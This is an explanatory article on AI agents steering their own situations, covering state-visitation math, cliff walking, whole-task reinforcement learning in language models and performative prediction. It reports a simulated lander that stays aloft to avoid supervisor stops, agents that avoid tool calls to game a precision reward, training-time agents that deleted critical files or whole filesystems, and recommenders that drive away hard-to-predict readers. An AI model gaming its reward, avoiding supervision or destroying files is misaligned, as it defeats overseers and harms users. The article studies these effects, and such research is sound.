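# AI agents that steer their own situations toward familiar or favorable contexts

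## What does it mean for an agent to steer its own situation?

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a game, a road, a code repository or a conversation. Each action helps determine the situation the agent faces next. For example, a chatbot might explain a tax rule and then offer to turn the explanation into a checklist. If the user accepts, the chatbot's next task is one it proposed itself, and chatbots write checklists well. If it had stopped after the explanation, the user might have asked a harder question about an exception to the rule. The offer therefore probably improves the chatbot's next answer, even though the chatbot knows no more tax law than before.

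Steering here means an agent's influence on which situations it meets next. Some papers use the same word for editing a network's internal activations, which is a different subject. The claim that an agent ends up in situations it handles well is easy to confuse with the claim that it goes there because it handles them well, which needs much more evidence.

Users follow some of the directions a chatbot proposes. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 exchanges. Users followed a direction the model had proposed in 18.3% of turns and let a proposal drop in another 24.6%, which means they took up roughly 43% of proposals. The share of conversations with at least one followed proposal rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and steering became noticeably more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. These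 figures are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels matched human labels only about 75% of the time. Users also seldom accept a proposal explicitly. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) counted only 29 explicit acceptances among 395 assistant proposals in public chat logs.

None of this shows that the next question was easier. Karnam and colleagues also counted requests for missing information as proposals, and a chatbot that asks which country the user pays tax in may be creating more work for itself. Even a simpler follow-up would prove little. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users' prompts get shorter and simpler after the first turn, but attributes this to people taking more care over their opening prompt.

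### From action to next state

The standard terms for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores for its actions. A *state* is the situation the agent is in at one step. For a chatbot, that means the text so far and the results of any tools it has called. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks the next action from what the agent observes. The *reward* is a number that scores the step. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the policy picks again. A policy therefore affects the total reward both through what it does in each state and through which states it reaches.

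To describe the second effect, let the policy run and record what fraction of steps it spends in each state. Those fractions form the *state-visitation distribution*, written d^π, where π stands for the policy. For a run of H steps, *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* (2018) defines it as a plain average over time:

$$d^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(s_t=s\mid \pi)$$

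The term inside the sum is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t if it follows π. Many papers weight early steps more heavily. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) weights step t by (1 − γ)γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.99, a step one hundred steps after the first counts for a little over a third as much as the first. The plain average is more natural for questions about where an agent spends its time in the long run.

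A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Sort all states into two groups, familiar and unfamiliar. At each step an agent in a familiar state leaves with probability a, and an agent in an unfamiliar state returns with probability b. Let p be the long-run share of steps in familiar states. Over a long run departures and returns must balance, so p × a = (1 − p) × b, which gives

$$p=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

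The share of time an agent spends in familiar states does not show whether it rarely leaves them or returns to them quickly. If its chance of leaving at each step (a) and its chance of returning (b) are both 0.1, the agent spends 50% of its time in familiar states. Raising b to 0.4 increases that share to 80%. The agent is as likely to leave as before, but its average excursion lasts 2.5 steps instead of 10. Keeping b at 0.1 and lowering a to 0.025 also gives 80%, but the agent then leaves on average only once every 40 steps it spends in familiar states, and its excursions still last 10 steps on average.

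The textbook section *11.2.6 Stationary and Limiting Distributions* proves that the starting point does not affect the long-run result. Its influence is multiplied by 1 − a − b at every step. With a = b = 0.1, that factor is 0.8, so about a tenth of the influence remains after ten steps, and a much shorter test mostly measures where the tester put the agent. There are two exceptions. If a and b are both 0, the agent never leaves its starting group. If both are 1, it switches groups at every step, and the odds for a given step never settle.

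Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks in familiar states and 50% in unfamiliar ones. When b goes from 0.1 to 0.4, its overall success rate rises from 70% to 82%, although it handles each kind of state exactly as well as before.

### Familiar states and favorable states

The toy case ties success to familiarity, and real agents often show the same link because practice helps, but the two properties are separate. A state is *familiar* if it resembles states that were common in training or earlier in the run. It is *favorable* if the agent's own policy scores well from it. A coding agent may have met the same installation failure thousands of times in training without learning to fix it, so the failure is familiar but unfavorable. A chess program that is a queen ahead in a position unlike any it has seen is in an unfamiliar but very favorable state. Favorability also depends on the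 player, since a narrow endgame advantage that a grandmaster would turn into a win may be of no use to a beginner.

"Favorable" refers to the agent's score, and an agent can score well without doing its task. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander with a supervisor that stops it whenever it descends too quickly near the ground. One training method rewarded the policy only for avoiding those stops, and the lander learned to stay high in the air, where it was never stopped but also never landed.

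### Drift, reward and design

If an evaluator finds that an agent spends most of its time in familiar or favorable states, there are at least three possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

The least dramatic kind is *unrewarded drift*, in which the agent's habits carry it toward certain states even though training didn't reward it for going there. Researchers can look for drift by starting the agent from many different places and seeing whether the runs end in similar states. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports such convergence in debates between copies of the same language model. A habit that training did reward would also make runs converge, so researchers have to check what training rewarded before calling the movement drift.

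In *rewarded steering*, training reinforced the movement because it raised the score. Steering is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner's outputs change its own later inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides three useful terms. An incentive to steer is *present* if steering would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to steer more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* it if it actually steers. For example, a news recommender's score might depend on predicting clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive the difficult ones away is present. But a learner that gets credit only for the next click may never discover it. So the fact that steering would raise the score is weak evidence of rewarded steering.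 An agent can also steer by accident, without any incentive.

Better evidence comes from changing what the agent is rewarded for in training and seeing whether the behavior grows or shrinks. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain why with the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. The mouse goes right. If the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse learns of this and goes left, then the cheese was its reason for going right. On their account, a system is trying to influence an outcome, rather than influencing it incidentally, only if it would adapt in this way.

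A trained network with frozen weights generally will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects, regardless of how it was trained. The training process does adapt, so the test has to include retraining. For the chatbot, that would mean training a second version that gets no extra reward from easy follow-up questions, then counting how often each version offers a checklist.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) approaches the same question through intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good for the robot as operating, so the robot did not intend the death. The same test applies to the chatbot's offer. Suppose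 an easy question is certain to come next whatever the chatbot writes. If a plain ending would then be just as good for the chatbot as the offer, it made the offer to get the easy question. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what the agent believes about the effects of its actions, and nobody can simply look up those beliefs in a large network.

*Designed steering* is easier to recognize, because the designers wrote it into the objective. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with the reward

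$$r(s_t)=\log p(s_t)$$

where p is a running estimate, from the states already seen in the episode, of how likely the new state is. States that resemble earlier ones pay more. Reading that formula settles what the designers asked for, though not whether the agent managed it. That takes measurement, preferably against a policy that acts at random in the same environment, since some environments keep almost any agent within a narrow range of states.

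The ChatGPT histories show why this kind of evidence matters. More users followed the model's suggestions after GPT-4o appeared. The conversations would look much the same whether the model had picked up a habit of closing with an offer, training had rewarded such offers because users liked them, or the developers had asked for them.

### What an agent can change

An agent can steer by entering or leaving a situation, as when a coding agent that is free to choose a programming language picks the one it writes best. It can also change its current situation. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outdoors in changing weather and builds itself a shelter. While building, the robot meets more unfamiliar states than it would standing still, so someone who watched only this stage would conclude that it liked novelty. An agent can also change others in its situation. For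 example, a chatbot's users may learn which phrasings get good answers and begin to write that way.

Biologists make similar distinctions for animals. *How Individualized Niches Arise* (Kaiser, Krohs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes niche choice and niche construction from niche conformance, in which the individual adjusts itself to its surroundings. Conformance corresponds to ordinary learning, which changes the agent but not its situation, so it does not count as steering.

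Influence on the other party is the hardest to demonstrate, because people also form habits on their own. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 chatbot users through about 140,000 sessions. Users settled into ways of asking within a handful of sessions, and wordings from their early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a mechanism that would fit these findings, in which the chatbot offers possibilities, the user picks among them, and "over time the field narrows".

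But the chat logs are correlational, and a person who sticks with whatever worked first would leave a similar record. Users did begin to vary their phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which suggests that the system matters. *Mind the Style* (2026), however, compared a friendly chatbot with a more direct one in short, task-focused chats and found little change in how participants wrote. It did not study longer interactions, where one would expect an effect to build up. There is fairly good evidence that users settle into habits, but still little that chatbots shape them.

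### Steering that people want

A driver who slows down when she sees ice ahead is steering her own situation in this sense. She changes it into one where her braking and cornering still work, and a self-driving car that failed to do the same would be dangerous. Reinforcement learning normally encourages this behavior, since designers mostly want an agent to move toward states with high reward.

Krueger and colleagues make the point with a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the crashes do not happen, so the system changes the events it predicts, as intended. The news recommender that drives away hard-to-predict readers also changes its inputs, but Krueger and colleagues consider that cheating because it changes the task it was supposed to solve. Scoring both systems on accuracy alone would wrongly favor the recommender, since the warning system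 would lose points for each crash it prevented, while the recommender would gain points when those readers left.

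## Why would training make an agent prefer states where its own policy works?

A self-driving car can learn to slow down before an icy bend even if nobody gives it a rule about ice. It crashes more often when it enters the bend fast, each crash lowers its score, and training makes it less likely to repeat the choices that led to the crash. The score has no term for how well the car handles a situation, so any preference it develops for situations it can handle comes from adding up reward over time.

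### Two ways to raise the score

An agent's average reward per step depends on how often it visits each state and on what it does there:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and r(s,a) is the reward for doing so. The inner sum measures how well the agent acts in one state, and d^π weights that state by how often the agent visits it. Training can therefore raise J by making the agent act better in the states it visits, or by making it visit states where it already acts well.

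The total does not show which of these happened. In the earlier toy case, the agent's success rate rose from 70% to 82% because it returned to familiar states more quickly. The rate would have risen by the same amount if the agent had learned to solve 74% of the unfamiliar tasks instead of 50%, with no change in where it spent its time.

An agent can influence its next state only through its actions. Each action earns a reward now and also moves the agent to another state, so training needs a way to credit an action for the states it leads to.

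### Whose later behavior counts

The *value* of a state, V^π(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows policy π. The *action value*, Q^π(s,a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then follows π. The *advantage*, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better action a is than what the policy would do in that state on average.

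These values depend on how the agent itself acts later, including its mistakes. If an agent usually mishandles a state, the state has a low value for that agent, even if a better agent could do very well from there.

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford used advantages to compare two policies exactly. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, give their result, the *performance difference lemma*, in this form, where both J and d^π give less weight to later steps:

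$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

We can calculate how much a new policy π′ gains over an old policy π by running π′. At each state it reaches, we measure how much better its action is than π's usual choice, assuming π takes over again immediately afterwards. The gain is the average of these differences.

*Beyond No Regret* (2021) gives a short proof for runs of a fixed length, without discounting. At each step of a run under the new policy, the expected advantage equals the reward at that step, plus the old policy's value for the next state, minus its value for the current state. When these advantages are summed over the run, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The sum is therefore the total reward of the new policy minus what the old policy would have earned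 from the same start.

The states in the lemma are those the *new* policy visits, and estimating them for every candidate policy would be impractical. As Touati and colleagues explain, common training methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) therefore score a candidate on the states that the old policy visited, and ignore the shift in which states are visited.

Training with that shortcut still rewards an agent for reaching better states. The advantage of an action already includes the value of the states it leads to, so the icy bend still lowers the advantage of driving fast toward it. But the shortcut is accurate only while the two policies visit similar states, and small changes in behavior can add up over a long task. Touati and colleagues cite a bound on how far the visited states can shift, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is 198 times the average change in the action probabilities.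 That is a worst case, but it explains why a policy that looks almost unchanged at each step may reach quite different states.

### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares two learners that differ only in whose later behavior they count when estimating an action's value. Each learner must cross a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff fills the bottom edge between the corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start.

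While it learns, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and moves in a random one of the four directions the other 10%. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of accidentally stepping off the cliff each time it moves from a square beside it. The shortest path passes 11 such squares, counting the start, so roughly a quarter of attempts to follow it end in a fall.

The method SARSA takes its name from the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each step it moves its estimate Q(S,A) a little way toward

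$$R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')$$

where R is the reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action that the agent actually takes there. Beside the cliff, A′ is sometimes a random step over the edge. The loss then lowers the estimate for the move that brought the agent to that square and, over many updates, for earlier moves that led toward it.

Q-learning moves its estimate toward a slightly different target:

$$R+\gamma\max_{a}Q(S',a)$$

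Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the estimated value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. If an agent walking along a cliff edge randomly steps off, the estimate for stepping off from that square drops. The estimate for walking along the edge stays high, because the best next action is still to keep walking.

Q-learning learns the path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never slips. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Both agents slip equally often, but the Q-learning agent does so beside the edge, so it keeps falling and collects less reward during training. If the rate of random actions gradually drops to zero, both methods settle on the edge path. A variant, Expected SARSA, averages over all the actions the agent might take next, weighted by their probabilities. It also collects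 more reward than Q-learning on this task, so SARSA's advantage does not depend on which next action the agent happens to sample.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make an agent prefer states it can handle. That depends on whether the value estimates include the agent's own errors, a choice that also matters for agents that people sometimes interrupt. Training for language models usually resembles SARSA in this respect, because it scores runs that the model itself produced, including its mistakes.

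### A short route and a long one

An even simpler case shows how the best choice changes with skill. An agent can take a short route of 6 steps beside a drop or a long one of 12 steps away from it. Each step costs 1. A fall costs 100 more and ends the run. If the agent falls with probability f at each step beside the drop, the expected cost of the short route is

$$C(f)=\big(1-(1-f)^{6}\big)\left(\frac{1}{f}+100\right)$$

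The first bracket is the chance of falling at some point. Dividing it by f gives the expected number of steps, and multiplying it by 100 gives the expected penalty for falls. At f = 5%, the agent falls in about 26.5% of runs and takes 5.3 steps on average, and its average penalty is about 31.8 for steps and falls combined.

| Chance of a fall per step | Expected cost, short route | Cost, long route | Cheaper route |
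|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 12 | short |
| 0.5% | 8.9 | 12 | short |
| about 1.05% | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 2% | 17.1 | 12 | long |
| 5% | 31.8 | 12 | long |

The map and the rewards are the same in every row, but an agent that falls on one step in 200 should take the short route, while one that falls on one step in 50 should avoid it. Each agent can learn which route to take from the average total reward of its past runs, without any concept of its own clumsiness.

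The lemma also shows how such an agent can get stuck. Suppose it takes the long route and would fall 5% of the time on the short one. Switching routes would raise its penalty by 19.8. Learning to walk safely beside the drop would gain it nothing by itself, because it never goes there. Making both changes would lower the penalty by 6, because flawless walking would remove 25.8 after the switch added 19.8. Training that starts from the agent's present behavior responds mainly to the increase. An agent that still tries the short route occasionally can practice there and may improve enough to switch, but one that has stopped exploring cannot. Q-learning is likewise guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

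### Credit for one reply or for a whole task

A common way to train a language model with reinforcement learning is to draw a prompt from a fixed collection, let the model write one reply, and score it. The quantity to maximize is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where x is a prompt, D the collection, y the reply and r its score. The policy appears only in the choice of reply. Nothing the model writes can change D, so the only way to a higher score is a better reply. The user's next message is not part of the calculation. In the earlier example of a chatbot that explains a tax rule and offers a checklist, the offer earns no credit for the easy question that follows it.

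Training may reward the offer in other ways. If human raters like replies that end with an offer, those replies score higher, and the chatbot learns to make offers without ever gaining from an easier conversation. A long reply is also a sequence of steps, because the model chooses each word based on the words before it. A model that solves geometry problems more reliably with coordinates than with classical proofs will get more reward if it sets up coordinates in its first line. Training on single replies thus rewards steering within a reply, but gives no credit for what happens after the reply ends.

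Training on whole tasks moves that limit. The model acts, receives a tool result or a message, acts again, and gets a score when the run ends. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to pass that score back when training an agent that operates graphical interfaces. Xiaomi's engineers split each run into turns to keep the training sequences short, but they compute the advantage from the whole run and assign it to every turn.

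Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair 16 times. It patches the faulty function in 8 runs, 6 of which succeed, and rewrites the whole module in the other 8, 2 of which succeed. With 1 point for success and 0 for failure, the average score is 0.5, so each successful run has an advantage of +0.5 and each failed run −0.5. The early choice to patch therefore has an average advantage of +0.25, and the choice to rewrite has −0.25. Training makes patching more common, although the rewrite may be the better repair for an agent that could carry it out.

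Whole-task training gives a model credit for influencing the user's next message only if that message depends on what the model wrote. If a simulated user always sends the same second request, the model can't learn to influence it. Training also gives no credit for effects after the run ends. An agent that leaves a repository in a state that makes tomorrow's task easier gets no credit for doing so if tomorrow's task is a separate run, although learners meant to be myopic sometimes influence their later inputs anyway.

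### Which models laboratories train this way

Several laboratories describe this kind of training in their reports. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. For *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI used more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments, as well as terminal work and multi-step searches. Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move from scoring single responses to "multi-step environment interaction". The model's tool-use training covers more than 150 simulated groups of software services, and the objective includes recovering from tool errors and handling instructions that arrive over several turns.

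*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, September 2026) describes training agents in single-turn and multi-turn environments that the company built from real workflows, including failures its employees had reported. During training, agents often deleted critical files, and some removed the whole filesystem. DeepSeek counts a run as a failure if the agent crashes its environment, so training can discourage the actions that lead to a crash as well as the crash itself.

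In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, among other research, for the model. That alone does not show whether the rewards were based on single replies or longer runs.

Most of this training concerns tasks with tools, where the next state is a test result, a web page or an error message. Conversations are harder to score, because people often want things that no program can check. *CM2* (2026) partly addresses this by replacing a final pass-or-fail check with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each turn. It trains in an environment where a language model simulates the tools, and it describes reinforcement learning for tool use over several turns and steps as "still underexplored". So the published evidence for whole-task credit is much stronger for coding and search agents than for chatbots whose reward depends on how a real user continues.

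### What whole-task rewards change

The choice of reward can change which situations a language model enters. In *ASTRA* (2026), researchers trained a tool-using agent several times with the same starting model, data and settings, changing only the reward. When the reward counted only precision, which penalizes incorrect or irrelevant tool calls, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training later collapsed. When the reward also counted how many sub-tasks the agent solved, the number of turns stayed stable. This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference. The agent trained on precision resembles the simulated lander that stayed in the air, because an agent can avoid wrong tool calls by making none.

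A more ordinary reward can have a similar effect. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two training methods on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training accuracy rose under both, but under the existing method, ReTool, the model increasingly answered without tools. Under the new method, TACA, it kept using them and did better on problems outside the training set. About 87% of TACA's correct answers came from runs that used tools. One possible explanation for ReTool's result, based on the route example, is that a model that is still clumsy with tools scores better without them, so it stops practicing before it becomes good at them. The comparison does not isolate that cause.

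Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine reward better states explicitly. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train robots with a bonus for states and actions that were more common in successful past runs than in failed ones. Up to a cap, the bonus is proportional to

$$\log\frac{w^{+}(s,a)}{w^{-}(s,a)}$$

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies in successful and failed runs. For one type of pretrained robot model, training converged about twice as fast as with a reward for success alone. They also prove that, in an environment without randomness, any policy that maximizes the combined reward also maximizes success. The proof depends on the fact that a robot that once succeeded from a state can do so again. This is designed steering, so it cannot show that an ordinary reward produces the same preference, but it does show that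 past success is a useful guide to where an agent should go.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate better actions from better states. They compared a language model with 4 billion parameters before and after whole-task training. Two of their tests were DeepCoder-MT, in which the model revises code over several turns, and FrozenLake, in which it crosses a grid of ice with holes. When the model had the full number of turns, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 48.3% to 59.0% on DeepCoder-MT and from 61.6% to 72.4% on FrozenLake.

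The researchers then put both versions in identical states, half taken from each version's runs, and sampled 16 actions per state from each version. The trained version acted better in only 46.8% of the coding states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states. Its improvement was mainly in responding to errors. When the researchers inserted an error just before the comparison, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. From the same error states on the coding test, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original.

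Recovering from errors is a way of acting better in particular states, so these gains don't require the model to seek out easier states. With only a quarter of the usual turns, and so little room to recover, the trained version did slightly worse than the original on both tests. Most of that weakness disappeared when Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training.

Their comparison also does not rule out steering, because it holds the states fixed and so does not count any gain from reaching different ones. On FrozenLake, the researchers scored each move by what would follow if a perfect player took over. Q-learning uses the same standard, which would give SARSA's safe detour on the cliff grid a lower score. Some of the trained model's apparently inferior moves could therefore be good moves for a player that makes mistakes. Rescoring them by what follows when the model itself keeps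 playing would show whether they are.

The same researchers found that training changed whole runs much more than single actions. On a set of terminal tasks, the original model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's actions than to its own. But the trained model's successful runs were far more probable under the trained policy than under the original one, with a log-likelihood ratio of about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's successful runs. This fits the point that small changes at each step can add up. It is weaker evidence that training changed which situations the model reached, because the ratio covers all the text the model wrote, including its reasoning, so a change in wording raises it even if the model opens the same files and runs the same commands.

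### Beyond the training tasks

In the cliff example, the agent stores a separate number for each action in each square, so learning about one square doesn't directly change its numbers for the others. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so rewards for coding runs can change how it behaves in conversations that nobody rewarded.

A model might carry habits from one task to another. A model that earned reward by breaking code repairs into small, testable pieces might also break a user's broad question into small pieces, and so end up in a conversation it handles well. Training would have rewarded this steering in the coding task, but the model would drift the same way in the conversation without being rewarded for it.

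A model might also learn the more general skill of estimating its own chance of success and moving toward situations where that chance is high. This skill would be useful in almost any task with a reward at the end. If a model with this skill received a tool that made a difficult route easy, it should take that route more often without further training, whereas a model that had only learned a habit of avoiding the route would probably keep avoiding it.

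Laboratories also work against avoidance, though usually for other reasons. DeepSeek deliberately keeps coding tasks on which its model performs poorly. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a similar set of tasks, on which the model rarely succeeded before reinforcement learning but often came close. A model cannot swap such a task for an easier one, and giving up earns no reward. It can still choose how to approach the task, but if only one approach works, training rewards it for learning that one.

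No one knows how much of any preference learned inside tasks carries over to open conversation, or whether it carries over as particular habits or as a general sense of what the model does well. Higher scores on the training tasks can't be used to distinguish between these two possibilities, because either would raise the scores.

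## Do learners change their own inputs when nobody asked them to?

A bank uses a credit model to predict which applicants will default. It charges risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. When the bank retrains the model on its own loan records, some of the outcomes in those records result from the model's earlier predictions. Whole-task training gives an agent credit for the consequences of its actions. This bank only wanted accurate predictions, but its model still changes its own inputs. It is harder to say whether training will favor the changes that make prediction easier.

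### Two ways to predict well

The loan example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which started a field of the same name. Most machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that appear once people are using it:

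$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here ℓ(z;θ) is the model's error on a case z. Because θ affects both the model's predictions and the data, a model can lower its risk either by predicting better or by producing data that are easier to predict.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

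It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

We can check for stability by comparing models on the same data, but we have to judge each model on the data it would produce to check for optimality.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, while the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is how strongly the coin's bias depends on X itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast moves it. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which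 matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts about 0.83, while the true probability is about 0.77.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast chance of heads | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual chance of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
| Error due to the coin's randomness | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Error due to a wrong forecast | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Total expected error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

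The optimal model is wrong about the odds by almost 7 percentage points, while the stable model is exactly right. The optimal model still scores better because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two effects. If φ is the model now in use, the risk of a new model θ is

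$$PR(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

They call the first term "learning" and the bracketed term "steering". If we replace the stable coin model with the optimal one, the error on the existing data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the resulting change in the coin lowers it by 0.0111, for a net decrease. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the same reasoning to companies. A firm that optimizes for the data its model will produce does at least as well as one that fits past data, because it can steer people toward more predictable behavior.

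### What ordinary retraining finds

Few developers search for the optimal model directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the usual process, in which developers fit a model, the data shift in response, and they fit again. In the coin example, suppose the first model always forecasts 50%, so θ = 0. The best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.2. Using that model changes the coin, so the next fit gives 0.24, then 0.248, and so on toward 0.25. Retraining leads to this stable model and never to the optimal one at 0.333, because each round fits data already collected and ignores how the new model will change the next batch.

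Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl in every direction) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that result from using such a model never contradict it. The bank could check a stable credit model against new loans for years and find no reason to replace it, even if a different model would make fewer errors on the loans that would result from its own use.

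*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) presents this as a safety advantage. A predictor that only tracks outcomes settles on a self-consistent forecast, but training does not push it to choose among such forecasts for a purpose. Which one it reaches depends on its starting point and the search procedure.

The blog post *Predictors as Agents* originally took the opposite view. In its example, Bob, an employee at an AI laboratory, asks the lab's powerful predictor what his colleague Alice will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her and she does. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she does. Either prediction would come true, and the post argued that the predictor would choose whichever was easier to get right in detail.

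Its author later withdrew the argument. If the model currently predicts one outcome 70% of the time and the other 30%, the outcomes then occur in those proportions. Training the model to match them therefore doesn't change the proportions, even if the rarer outcome is easier to predict. The model may still drift toward outcomes that are simpler to learn, but training wouldn't be rewarding that drift, because it never compares the two futures and keeps the better-scoring one. Some other training methods do make this comparison.

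### Two tests for myopic learners

The coin example shows that ordinary retraining can miss a way to score better by steering. Krueger and colleagues asked which training methods find such strategies. A myopic news recommender gets no credit for which readers come back, so the incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers stays *hidden* from it. Changing the training method can reveal that incentive. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it cannot learn which articles drive readers away, or because changing readers' interests raises its score more.

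Complex systems are hard to interpret because a recommender that doesn't influence its readers may only lack the skill to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, and a learner fails if it accepts a lower score now to get better inputs later.

In the prediction test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step. An unseen state s, either 0 or 1, controls the spread of the first number:

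$$y_1\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,s\sigma^{2}),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for y₂ exceeds 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Both y₁ and y₂ average zero, so predicting zero for each is best for the current step. But if the learner predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this has an average error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for a learner that always predicts zero.

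The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1. Constant defection therefore earns −1/2 per step, and constant cooperation earns 0. The agent cannot see its previous move, and it learns with a discount factor of 0, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. A truly myopic learner should defect. Cooperation is the undesired result in this test because it means that the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, which its designers had tried to prevent.

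Plain learners passed both tests, showing at most a trace of the hidden strategy. Krueger and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent for the predictions and REINFORCE for the game. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

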